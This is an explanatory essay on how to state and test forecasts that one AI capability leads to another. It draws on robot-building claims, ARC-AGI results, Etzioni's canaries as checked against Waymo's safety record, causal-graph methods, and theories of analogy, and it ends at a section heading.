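# Testing forecasts that one AI capability implies another

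## What it means to predict one AI capability from another

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often say that once AI systems can do one thing, they will soon be able to do another. Such a forecast is a linking claim. Some people once expected a machine that could beat chess masters to be close to general intelligence, and many now expect AI that writes software to take over AI research. Governments, companies and individuals have to plan for abilities that no AI system has yet, and the most obvious evidence available to them is what AI systems can already do.

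In 2026 Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, made a fairly typical claim linking one AI capability to another. He expects that once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous acts, the AI needed to chain them into complex tasks will already be available. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, he thinks that in less than two years this will produce a robot that can assemble others like itself.

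The claim has four parts. The first capability is reliable dexterity, and the second, which Gajewski expects to follow, is building another robot of the same kind. His reason is that today's AI models already have the planning ability, so only dexterity is missing. The lag between the two capabilities is "less than two years", but its starting point is ambiguous. The two years could run from the day Gajewski spoke, in which case dexterity also has to arrive within them, or from the day a robot becomes reliably dexterous, in which case they have not started yet.

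Each part of the forecast can fail separately. Hindustan Times noted that making a robot do a task once is much easier than making it do the task hundreds of times a day for years, and that wires break after enough bending. If dexterous robots arrived but their wires kept snapping halfway through building another robot, Gajewski would have been right about the planning but wrong that only dexterity was missing.

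Many statements that sound like linking claims lack one of the parts. AlphaGo, a program from the AI lab DeepMind, retired from competition after beating the world's best players of the board game Go. Hassabis and Silver (2017) then wrote in *AlphaGo's next move* that its developers would turn to general algorithms that "could one day help scientists" with disease, energy and materials. They gave no lag, so no one could call the forecast wrong in any particular year. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later told Fortune that he expected breakthrough moments in robotics within about 18 months (*How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma*, 2026), but he named no earlier capability that would bring them.

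### Reasons for expecting a link

People who make linking claims give at least five different reasons:

- Both abilities draw on one general ability. ARC Prize (2024), a nonprofit that runs a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, expected a program that solved the puzzles to be free of the errors that make people distrust AI products, because solving them takes exact generalisation to unfamiliar tasks.
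- The first capability is a component of the second, as predicting the shape of a protein is one step in designing a drug that binds to it.
- The first capability is a tool for building the second: DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve found a new way to multiply matrices, an operation at the heart of nearly all modern neural networks, so skill at finding algorithms might speed up the building of better AI.
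- The two domains are alike, so the same method should work in both. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, took AlphaGo's success at searching the vast space of Go positions as a sign that AI could also cope with the complexity of protein folding.
- The two abilities go together in people: nearly everyone who wins a medal in a mathematics olympiad also has ordinary common sense, so an AI system that wins one should have it too.

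The reason one capability predicts another affects how long a lag to expect. If the first is a component of the second, the lag depends on what else the second one needs. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 solved protein structure prediction in 2020, but Hassabis told Fortune that knowing the structure is "only one small part" of drug discovery, a process that takes ten years on average and fails about nine times in ten. In February 2026, the cancer drugs at Isomorphic, the company he founded to do the rest, were still in early pre-clinical testing.

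When two domains are alike, the method transfers between them, but people have to build the new system. AlphaGo itself never proved a theorem. DeepMind's staff built AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours from the rules alone, and later AlphaProof, which combined AlphaZero's search with language models and, together with a geometry system, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hassabis, writing to mark AlphaGo's tenth anniversary, listed transfers that worked. By contrast, critics whom ARC Prize answered in 2024 complained that Go, poker and chess were solved toy problems that led to little of practical value.

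### Why human abilities are a poor guide

The argument from people is the most natural of the five, but the weakest for machines. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, used the phrase "jagged intelligence" for models that could solve complex mathematical problems yet make mistakes about whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Abilities are jagged when they are high on some tasks and low on others that people find about equally hard or easier. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traced the wording for the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Ethan Mollick replied to Karpathy's post by pointing him to a 2023 paper in which Mollick and his co-authors had described a "jagged technological frontier", and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it.

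Karpathy wrote, in a post that The Indian Express quoted in April 2026, that many kinds of knowledge and problem-solving in the human brain are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. His *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026) explains why language models differ, starting with training. Evolution optimised human brains for the survival of a tribe, whereas companies optimise language models to imitate text, collect rewards on mathematics puzzles and win users' votes. Where a machine can check the answers, developers can reward a model for getting them right, and its ability rises sharply around those tasks but need not rise elsewhere.

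The mix of abilities in AI systems can look very odd. In the summer of 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, when Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, they told him to walk.

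A jagged profile describes particular models at a particular date. The Indian Express illustrated jaggedness with ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of game-like puzzles without instructions, none of which the leading systems could then master. By September an OpenAI model had completed nearly all of them. Jaggedness undermines inference from people to machines, but it does not show that the abilities of AI models are unrelated to one another. Whether they are related has to be measured on the models.

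### Benchmarks, proxies and elicitation

Researchers usually measure AI abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets them compare models. The score is a proxy for the capability that forecasters care about, and proxies can mislead in several ways. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described some of them in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. OpenAI's GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, a strong sign that it had already seen the earlier ones. A neural network that classified skin lesions accurately turned out to rely partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, since doctors more often put one beside a malignant lesion. Exams written for people are also a problem because they are designed for candidates who have not memorised thousands of books. A bar exam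 may therefore predict very little about a model's ability to practise law, even if it predicts how well a person will do as a lawyer.

Jim Fan, director of robotics at the chipmaker Nvidia, describes a similar "blind gymnast" problem in robotics. A robot can practise a routine endlessly in simulation and perform it superbly, then crash at the first unexpected kerb. A video of a somersault would therefore be a poor proxy for reliable dexterity in a test of Gajewski's claim.

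A score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to get a model to show what it can do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for one model under two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a task). In the standard harness, where Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%. In a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long histories, it reached 99.9%. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a similar effect in robotics. Language models mostly fail when they must drive a robot's joints directly, but they can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. So whether the planning ability in Gajewski's reason "already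 exists" depends partly on the software that connects the model to the motors.

Weak elicitation of either capability can distort a test of a linking claim. It makes the first capability seem to arrive late, which shortens the apparent lag, and it can hide the second capability, so that the link seems to have failed when it held.

### Enough, needed, and usually before

"A leads to B" can mean at least three things, and different observations count against each.

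If A is enough for B, any system with A will have B by the end of the lag, so a system that has A but still lacks B by then is evidence against the claim. ARC Prize made such a claim when it wrote that a solution to ARC-AGI would, at a minimum, cure the unreliability of AI products. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the puzzles, above ARC Prize's target of 85%, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 still failed on some very easy tasks. A defender could reply that o3 used far too much computation to count as a solution. That reply is harder to make for Claude Opus 5, which scored 97.5% on the same series of puzzles in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), when no one thought the errors of AI models had been cured.

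Forecasters can also fail to predict that one ability will be enough for another. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI systems that solved the games to need many more actions than people. With the better harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now observes that once a frontier model works out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a human.

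The claim that A is needed for B means that no system will have B without A. One system with B but not A would refute it, but systems with A but not B would not, however many there were. ARC Prize called beating its puzzles "necessary, but not sufficient" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It was therefore consistent in declining to call either o3 or Astra an AGI. Hassabis made a similar claim when he wrote that a truly general AI needs to understand the physical world. Neither claim has been properly tested, because that would require a general AI to examine.

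An older claim about what computers need was tested, and it failed. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) quotes an influential 2013 economics paper in which Frey and Osborne wrote that the tasks computers can perform ultimately depend on whether a programmer can write rules for every contingency. Language models now do many tasks for which nobody wrote the rules.

The claim that A usually comes before B is weaker. It concerns the order of arrival over many cases, so one reversal is little evidence against it, and it would take many to refute it. Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, supports claims of this kind. Erdil reasoned from it that AI should match people at scientific reasoning before it matches them at perception and movement, for which evolution has given humans very efficient algorithms. Such a claim doesn't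 imply how long B will take to follow A, or that the two are causally linked. A may regularly come before B only because both become possible with more computing power and B needs more of it.

### Why forecasters cannot just extend a trend

A forecaster may not need a linking claim for a task that AI can already do in part. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepted that extrapolating past progress is often more reliable for such tasks. Extrapolation fails for tasks that AI cannot do at all, because the past scores are all zero and show no trend to extend.

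On the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, for example, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. A straight line through those two points rises by 1.25 points a year and reaches 85% in 2088. The o3 result came within months. ARC Prize attributed it to a new method, searching through possible chains of reasoning while answering, and said that using more computation on GPT-4 would not have produced it. OpenAI had also trained o3 on part of the public puzzle set, and ARC Prize could not tell how much that contributed. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster still. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and Astra's results followed in September.

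Erdil also argued that forecasters who start from what AI can do now tend to assume that future AI will do the same sort of thing better and more cheaply. He reproduced a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do at the time. The table omits programming, mathematics, question answering and image generation. Erdil saw the same mistake in Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu started with the roughly 20% of tasks that large language models (LLMs) could affect, kept the 23% of those worth automating, and applied a modest saving to the resulting 4.6% of all tasks. Erdil thought this reasonable for "LLMs, but better" and wrong for a decade in which AI would learn to do tasks it could not yet do at all.

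Erdil's own alternative starts from the human brain, which proves that a system with limited computing power and limited data can do these tasks. He estimated that AI developers already have enough of both for most tasks and lack only a good enough learning algorithm. He assumed that finding one would take somewhere between the computation the field has used so far, 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and the most that evolution could have used, 10^45, with every order of magnitude in that range equally likely. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives a chance of up to 20%. He halved this to account for model uncertainty and got a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He considered that figure too low because it ignores ways of using more computation to make up for a worse algorithm.

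That number depends heavily on the even spread he assumed, and it covers human-level AI as a whole. For specific tasks, such as running a laboratory or assembling a robot, it gives little more than a rough order of arrival. A linking claim can be more specific because it uses AI's record on one task, and a stated reason, to predict what AI will do on a task where it has no record. Erdil's objection still applies when the only reason is that the second task resembles what AI does today. Economists in the late 2010s, for example, expected AI to remain a machine for making predictions and just become cheaper, but the software that came next wrote essays and computer code.

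## How to state the forecast so that it can be refuted

Gajewski's forecast about robots that build robots has all four parts of a linking claim, but it would still be hard to prove wrong. He did not define reliable dexterity, and he left open how much of the second robot the first one must assemble by itself. A forecaster can settle such matters before any results come in. Applied to Gajewski's claim, with made-up figures, the procedure has five steps:

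1. Name a test and a threshold for each capability. For reliable dexterity, a robot might have to perform ten listed acts, such as driving a screw or seating a connector, and succeed in at least 990 of 1,000 attempts at each. For the second capability, it might have to assemble a working copy of itself from loose parts in five attempts out of ten.
2. Fix the lag and the day it starts, for example 24 months from the day on which testers first publish a pass on the dexterity test.
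3. Fix the elicitation and the judge. The forecast should specify which software the robot may run, whether a person may steer it remotely and how much practice it gets. It should also name who decides whether the robot passed, preferably someone who neither builds robots nor made the forecast.
4. Give the probability that the second capability will arrive within the lag if the first arrives, and the probability that it will arrive in the same period if the first does not.
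5. Write down in advance how each possible outcome will change the forecaster's mind.

People have managed the first step for events much vaguer than robot assembly. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three generalists with excellent forecasting records. They asked which events would shift each person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions with fixed conditions. One question is about AI systems taking away people's basic freedoms. The answer is yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, or meet one of three similar conditions.

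The third step alone can decide the result. GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was well below 85% in one harness and well above it in the other, so a forecaster who set an 85% threshold without naming the harness could have claimed either outcome.

### Why one probability is not enough

P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. Claims that A implies B usually come with at most this number, but a high value doesn't show a link if B is just as likely without A. For example, one could forecast that if a robot can fold shirts reliably by the end of 2027, language models will score higher on programming benchmarks by the end of 2029 than they do now. P(B | A) is about 99%, but P(B | not A) is also about 99%, because the models will almost certainly improve whether or not any robot folds shirts. Learning that a robot can fold shirts therefore doesn't help forecast the scores.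 If B instead has a 10% chance with A and a 1% chance without it, A is strong evidence for B, even though B remains unlikely.

The second probability has a practical catch. "Within 24 months of A" means nothing if A never happens, because the lag never starts. Calendar dates get round this. Gajewski's claim could become: if a robot passes the dexterity test by the end of 2027, there is a 60% chance that a robot will assemble a copy of itself by the end of 2029, and if none passes by then, the chance is 15%. (The second figure is above zero partly because dexterity might still arrive in 2028.)

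The two figures also have to fit the forecaster's other beliefs. Someone who gives the dexterity test a 30% chance of being met by the end of 2027 must give the self-copying robot an overall chance of 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 15%, or 28.5%. If they have told investors 50%, one of the figures has to change.

McCaslin and colleagues asked eight skilled forecasters how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event happened and if it did not. They then calculated how much the answer to each question would shift a forecaster's estimate on average, which depends on how likely the event is as well as on how much it would matter. In the robot example, passing the dexterity test would raise the chance of B from 28.5% to 60% and not passing would lower it to 15%, for an average shift of about 19 points. If the test had only a 1% chance of being passed, the same conditional probabilities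 would give an average shift of less than one point.

Of the 13 interview questions compared with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites, nine were more informative than all ten. A well-known bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test scored 0.27% of the maximum. Even the best interview question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI, scored only 6.34%. The group of forecasters was small. The first questions close in 2030, so nobody knows yet whether the forecasters will change their minds as they said they would. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public make the same kind of paired forecast for four of the questions.

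### Deciding beforehand what each outcome means

The fifth step needs a rival forecast. Suppose a sceptic thinks dexterity is irrelevant and gives the self-copying robot a 15% chance whether or not a robot passes the dexterity test. A robot then passes the test in 2027, and by the end of 2029 one has assembled a copy of itself. Gajewski's side gave that a 60% chance, so it was four times as probable on Gajewski's view as on the sceptic's. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, multiplies the odds of Gajewski's view against the sceptic's. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give Gajewski's an 80% chance of being right. If no robot has copied itself by then, the factor is 40% divided by 85%, or 0.47, and that chance should fall to about 32%.

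So a failure would be far from refuting a forecast of 60%. If Gajewski's side had said 95%, a failure would have lowered that person's confidence in its view from 50% to about 6%. The more confident the forecast, the more a failure counts against it. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky made their views testable in this way by publishing different probabilities for the same olympiad mathematics result. A forecaster can also work out in advance how the odds should shift during the lag.

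The forecast should also cover two other outcomes. If no robot passes the dexterity test by the end of 2027, both sides gave the self-copying robot the same 15% chance, so whatever happens next favours neither. If a robot assembles a copy of itself without passing the test, then either dexterity was not the missing capability or the test measured the wrong thing. The forecaster should say beforehand which conclusion to draw, because afterwards it will be very tempting to blame the test.

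### Etzioni's canaries

In 2020 Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, wrote an article for MIT Technology Review about warning signs of human-level AI. He called them canaries, after the birds whose collapse warned coal miners of bad air. He ruled out victories at games such as Go, because human engineers had done most of the work of framing the problem. His four canaries were:

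- the automatic formulation of learning problems, in which a machine decides what it needs to learn, gathers and labels the data and makes use of feedback, as a learner driver does with parallel parking;
- self-driving cars, but only once they achieve human-level driving, since he did not count limited ones that merely reduce accidents;
- AI doctors that can interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues, and can cope with a wide range of tasks and unforeseen circumstances;
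- limited versions of the Turing test, which a voice assistant such as Alexa would pass by holding a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

Once a canary collapsed, Etzioni wrote, people would have "ample time" before human-level AI to design off-switches and agree on red lines.

Gajewski gave a maximum lag, so his forecast is wrong if the second capability takes longer than that to arrive. Etzioni gave a minimum, so his is wrong if human-level AI comes soon after a canary falls, or before any has fallen. But Etzioni did not put a number on "ample" or say whether to measure the lag from the first canary to fall or the last.

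A contributor to the forum LessWrong reprinted the article with objections in *Response to Oren Etzioni*. He agreed that human-level AI would be close once machines could formulate their own learning problems or do a doctor's whole job, but asked how there could then be ample time. A canary's fall could be a real warning and still probably leave a decade if, for example, human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving within ten years of the fall and a 60% chance within thirty, compared with 2% and 15% while the canary stood. Etzioni gave no probabilities, so readers cannot tell whether he believed anything like this.

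The LessWrong contributor also complained that Etzioni had called his question "concrete" and "empirical" while relying on intuition about which technologies would come first. He thought Etzioni's conclusion was wrong even if the canaries were good ones, because preparation might take many years. Writing as Covid-19 spread, he compared waiting for them to funding disease control only after a local epidemic has begun. His objection holds whenever the lag between the canaries and what they warn of is shorter than the time needed to prepare.

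Other readers of the reply discussed Winograd schemas, sentence puzzles that require working out what a word like "it" refers to. Etzioni had tried one on Alexa, which failed. One reader pointed out that the language model GPT-2 had already raised the best machine score from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people. Another doubted that even a human-level score would mean much, because developers can target such a narrow format. They were disagreeing about the first step of the procedure, and Etzioni could have settled the matter by naming a test.

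### The canaries in late 2026

The driving canary could be judged if it were defined to fall on the day an organisation independent of the operator reports that a driverless service open to the public has had at least 50% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, over at least 40 million miles. Under this forecast, the chance of human-level AI within ten years of that day is 10%. If the canary has not fallen by the end of 2030, the chance of human-level AI in the ten years after that is 2%. Human-level AI also needs a test, perhaps that AI systems complete 90% of a random sample of office tasks at least as well as the people who normally do them, as judged by those people's employers.

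On this version, the canary has fallen. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million driverless miles, against 4.06 for people. The study's data ended in 2024, but the results came out in July 2026. Counting from the end of the data would start the lag a year and a half earlier, which hardly matters if the forecast allows ten years but would use up most of Gajewski's two.

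Etzioni would probably reject this version, since he explicitly excluded cars that only reduce accidents. His phrase "human-level driving" could mean several other things, and the state of the canary depends on which:

| Meaning of "human-level driving" | Evidence | Canary |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes per mile than people, by the company's own count | 0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for people | Fallen |
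| Fewer crashes than people in every city studied | Higher rate than people in Austin, 2021 to 2024 | Standing |
| Service on every kind of road that a driving licence covers | Waymo has paused its freeway rides | Standing |
| Sound handling of rare situations | Recalls over closed lanes and police hand signals | Standing, unless people do no better |

El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's count covers 271.3 million miles in five cities up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 15 injury collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. Waymo also counts 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. However, according to an earlier edition of the page where Waymo publishes these figures, the human benchmark is for surface streets, and Quartz (2026) reported that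 analysts cautioned that the cars drive only on urban roads that have already been mapped. The Austin result comes from Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

In November 2026, Waymo had trouble with the sort of atypical situation that Etzioni had worried about. California barred its cars from freeways after three of them entered closed construction zones in Burlingame and another tried to drive around a highway patrol car holding back traffic, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One recall was for driving into closed lanes, which had led to no collisions or injuries, and Waymo was still working on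 the remedy. The other followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Federal investigators were also examining why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. Most of those violations came after the software update meant to prevent them, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

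Human drivers also pass school buses and misunderstand police officers. To judge whether Waymo's cars are worse at this than people, we would need the human rate for the same mistakes, which the crash figures do not provide. On balance, the canary in Etzioni's own sense has not yet fallen, mainly because of the freeways, though it is much closer to falling than he expected when he wrote.

The doctor canary can also be read in more than one way. Etzioni accepted in 2020 that AI could already analyse medical images with superhuman accuracy, but he considered this a small part of a doctor's work. If the test is reading scans, AI had passed it before he named the canary. He also wanted AI to do the rest of the job, including interviewing patients and consulting other doctors, so a fair test would have to compare an AI system with doctors on whole cases involving live patients.

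By Etzioni's own wording, the conversation canary has fallen, most likely when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On a stricter reading, in which the assistant must not fail basic questions about the physical world, it had not fallen by late 2025, when chatbots told Weeraman to walk to the garage that was supposed to repair his car. Counting from November 2022, four years have passed, and ARC Prize, for one, still declines to call any system generally intelligent. Etzioni was right if "ample time" meant three years, but if it meant ten, his forecast can't be confirmed until 2032.

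Of Etzioni's canaries, automatic problem formulation is the hardest to judge. One person might say AI has achieved it when an agent gathers data and trains a classifier for a purpose someone gave it, while another might require the agent to choose the purpose too. Etzioni's comparison with a learner driver, who starts from a wish to be independent of parents, suggests the stricter reading, but he set no test for either.

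### Finding canaries with a causal graph

Etzioni picked his canaries by his own judgement. Cremer and Whittlestone took up his idea in *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a 2020 workshop paper, and proposed a systematic way to find canaries. They gave a fuller account in *Artificial Canaries* (2024), a book chapter first published as a journal article in 2021.

Their method starts with an event that people want warning of. Organisers interview experts from many disciplines to list milestones on the way to it, and ask them only about what they know. Machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of the path to human-level AI, but they know the weaknesses of the methods they use every day, and psychologists know which human abilities machines still lack. The organisers then turn each weakness into a milestone.

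Next, the experts draw a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. They can also choose a stronger meaning, such as that B needs A. They discuss the arrows and vote if they cannot agree. Finally, they identify the canaries, which are the milestones that many others depend on (those with the most outgoing arrows) and the bottlenecks that lie on the only route to something important.

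One of Cremer and Whittlestone's two illustrations is about manipulating voters with AI. The organisers would interview people who run online political campaigns about what holds them back, and might hear that voters stop talking to a bot once they realise what it is. Experts on language technology and specialists in how children and animals acquire language would then map the milestones towards more convincing bots. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested that sentiment analysis, the automatic recognition of opinions and feelings in text, might turn out to be a canary. They did not carry out the interviews, so the illustration shows how the method would work but contains no findings.

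The other illustration concerns high-level machine intelligence, defined as AI that performs like an average adult on the cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. For this one, Cremer and Whittlestone actually interviewed 25 experts, 14 of them in machine learning or computer science. They asked questions such as what deep learning would never be able to do, and got more than thirty milestones, from grammar to common sense. They then drew the arrows between milestones themselves. For example, they supposed that handling abstract concepts is a prerequisite for reasoning about things one cannot observe, which in turn matters for reasoning about causes.

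The two candidate canaries in their 2020 graph were symbol-like representation (an internal code of discrete, reusable parts) and flexible memory (the ability to store knowledge and later retrieve and revise it). They argued that a system needs flexible memory to keep learning as new data arrive, to plan when rewards come long after actions, and to compare a new situation with an old one. The later version added a third, the ability to posit unobservable things such as intentions. Both versions used the same 25 interviews, so the choice of canaries depends quite heavily on who draws the graph's arrows and how.

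Cremer and Whittlestone admitted most of the method's weaknesses. Poorly understood milestones will probably split into several, and new arrows can turn an ordinary milestone into a canary. The map is less reliable for more abstract events. A wrong map could direct attention to the wrong research, and even a good one could speed up the progress it was meant to warn of. They still preferred an uncertain map to none, because researchers already bet on private maps whenever they choose a project. For anyone making a linking claim, the most serious gap is that the arrows don't show how long one milestone takes to follow another. Cremer and Whittlestone left timescales to future work and accepted that some canaries might come too late to be useful.

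The arrows also lack tests, which makes the map difficult to check six years later. It showed symbol-like representation underlying grammar and mathematical reasoning. Language models now write grammatical prose and solve olympiad problems, but whether they do so using discrete, reusable representations depends on a definition that nobody fixed in 2020. Flexible memory is no easier to check. Many AI products now store notes between conversations and retrieve them, which sounds like what the experts described. But Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, counts these as external stores attached to a model that does not itself change, and found no system by early 2026 that revised its own learned picture of the world as it went along. If the graph had included a threshold for each milestone, someone could have checked the map by now.

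### Forecasting that there is no link

A forecast that one ability will not lead to another also needs conditions under which it would be false. Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, made five predictions, mostly of this kind. They follow from a theory that general intelligence depends on 23 separate properties, such as causal reasoning and the ability to take part in institutions, and that progress on one does not carry over to the rest.

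One prediction is that progress on symbol grounding, which means connecting words to the things they stand for, will not transfer to causal reasoning. Bakshi names example benchmarks for both. The prediction fails if scores on the two kinds of benchmark have a Spearman correlation above 0.7 across at least ten leading model families within the same twelve months. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Another prediction is that no single advance in model design will bring proportional gains in both robotics tasks and formal reasoning within one generation of models. It fails if one release, with the same weights and no fine-tuning for the tasks, improves on both by amounts within a factor of two of each other. Requiring the same weights and no fine-tuning fixes how the capability is elicited,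 and would rule out counting a language model that only supervises a separately trained robot controller, as in Anthropic's tests.

Bakshi's rule is to compare model families, such as Claude or GPT, instead of individual models. Models from one company share training data and design, and later ones tend to be better at nearly everything, so ten versions of Claude would probably show a high correlation between almost any two benchmarks. Ten families are closer to ten independent observations, but they are still not fully independent, because companies train on overlapping text and the richest ones can pay to improve many capabilities at once. A correlation above 0.7 could therefore appear without any transfer, and Bakshi would have to give up a prediction that might be true.

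Ten families is also a small sample. By the usual approximation, an observed correlation of 0.7 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The threshold makes the prediction refutable without making the test reliable. A result of 0.6 would be almost as strong evidence against the theory as 0.7, but it would not refute the prediction. Stating a probability for each range of results would handle this better than a single cut-off.

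Bakshi also allows testers to replace the named benchmarks with others of comparable difficulty, since benchmarks become outdated. This is sensible, but a defender of the forecast who disliked a result could use it to dispute the choice of test. Testers would have to commit to a replacement before seeing any scores on it.

The main thing missing from these predictions is an end date. As an example of failed transfer, Bakshi cites the drop from o3's high score on the first ARC-AGI puzzles to scores between single digits and about 24% on their successor, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. A similar drop on ARC-AGI-3 lasted only a few months, until Astra's results in September 2026. Developers may have trained for the new puzzles, so the recovery does not prove transfer either. But a forecaster who says that one ability will not bring another should also say how long that will hold.

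## How to judge whether two domains are alike in the ways that matter

Hassabis expected AI to cope with protein folding partly because AlphaGo had coped with the vast number of possible positions in Go. The number of possible diets is also vast, but AlphaGo's method would not help find the healthiest one. A game of Go has a winner within hours. A new diet, in an example from the AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), is easy to propose but takes years to test. Two domains can therefore share a striking feature without the same method working in both, so a forecaster who relies on a likeness has to know which likenesses matter. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied that question.

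### What makes an analogy a good one

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might well have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) offers a way to analyze such arguments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) applies it to Reid's. Facts about Earth go in one column and facts about Mars in another. In terms that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, the known similarities are the positive analogy and the known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of facts about Earth that may or may not have a counterpart on Mars, as far as anyone knows. Life belonged to the neutral analogy, as did much else, and John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected Reid's argument because people knew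 so little about the planets.

Hesse also separated horizontal relations, which are likenesses between the columns, from vertical relations, which connect the facts within one column. All of Reid's points were horizontal. He gave no reason to think that having a moon has anything to do with having inhabitants. Hesse required a causal connection, inside the first domain, between the shared features and the feature someone wants to infer. She also rejected an analogy if the second domain lacked something essential to the first. Physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a fluid, but they later discovered that heat is not conserved. For Hesse that ended the analogy, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

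Her causal condition is arguably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including its crooked path and sulphurous smell, and suggested that pointed metal would attract lightning as it did laboratory electricity. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this thirteenth one, but the correlation was strong and he was right. He also called for an experiment to test his suggestion.

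The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. This kind of likeness is a structural analogy. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, give the example of an electric circuit, which is like a plumbing system even though wires look nothing like pipes. On Gentner's account, a relation that belongs to a connected system is more likely to carry over from one domain to the other than an isolated one. By that standard, a mathematical proof has more in common with a game of Go than with a legal brief. A proof and a brief are both written arguments, but proof and Go both have permitted moves and fixed rules that determine whether a series of moves has succeeded.

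Matching structure can still mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of microbes living in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that there might be life on Mars. The argument is weaker for today's frozen Mars than for the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, even though today's Mars is more like Antarctica, because cold makes life less likely. So one has to know whether each shared relation helps or hinders the result, not just how many there are.

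The philosopher Paul Bartha deals with this by starting inside the first domain. He sets two conditions:

- Prior association: there must be a clear connection, in the first domain, between the shared features and the feature to be inferred.
- Potential for generalisation: there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the second domain, and no critical difference known to break it.

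Suppose someone knows that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and guesses that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Bartha would judge this guess by the proof for rectangles, not by the number of similarities between rectangles and boxes. He would write out the proof, list every concept and assumption it uses, and check whether any is known to have no counterpart in three dimensions.

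No general rule determines which similarities between two domains matter. Bartha (2020) agreed with the philosopher John Norton that there is no universal logic of analogy, and Norton holds that each analogy depends on particular facts about the domains. Archaeologists, for instance, use lists of criteria specific to their field. AI forecasters need a similar list, starting with the reasons a method worked in the first domain.

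### Five questions about a pair of domains

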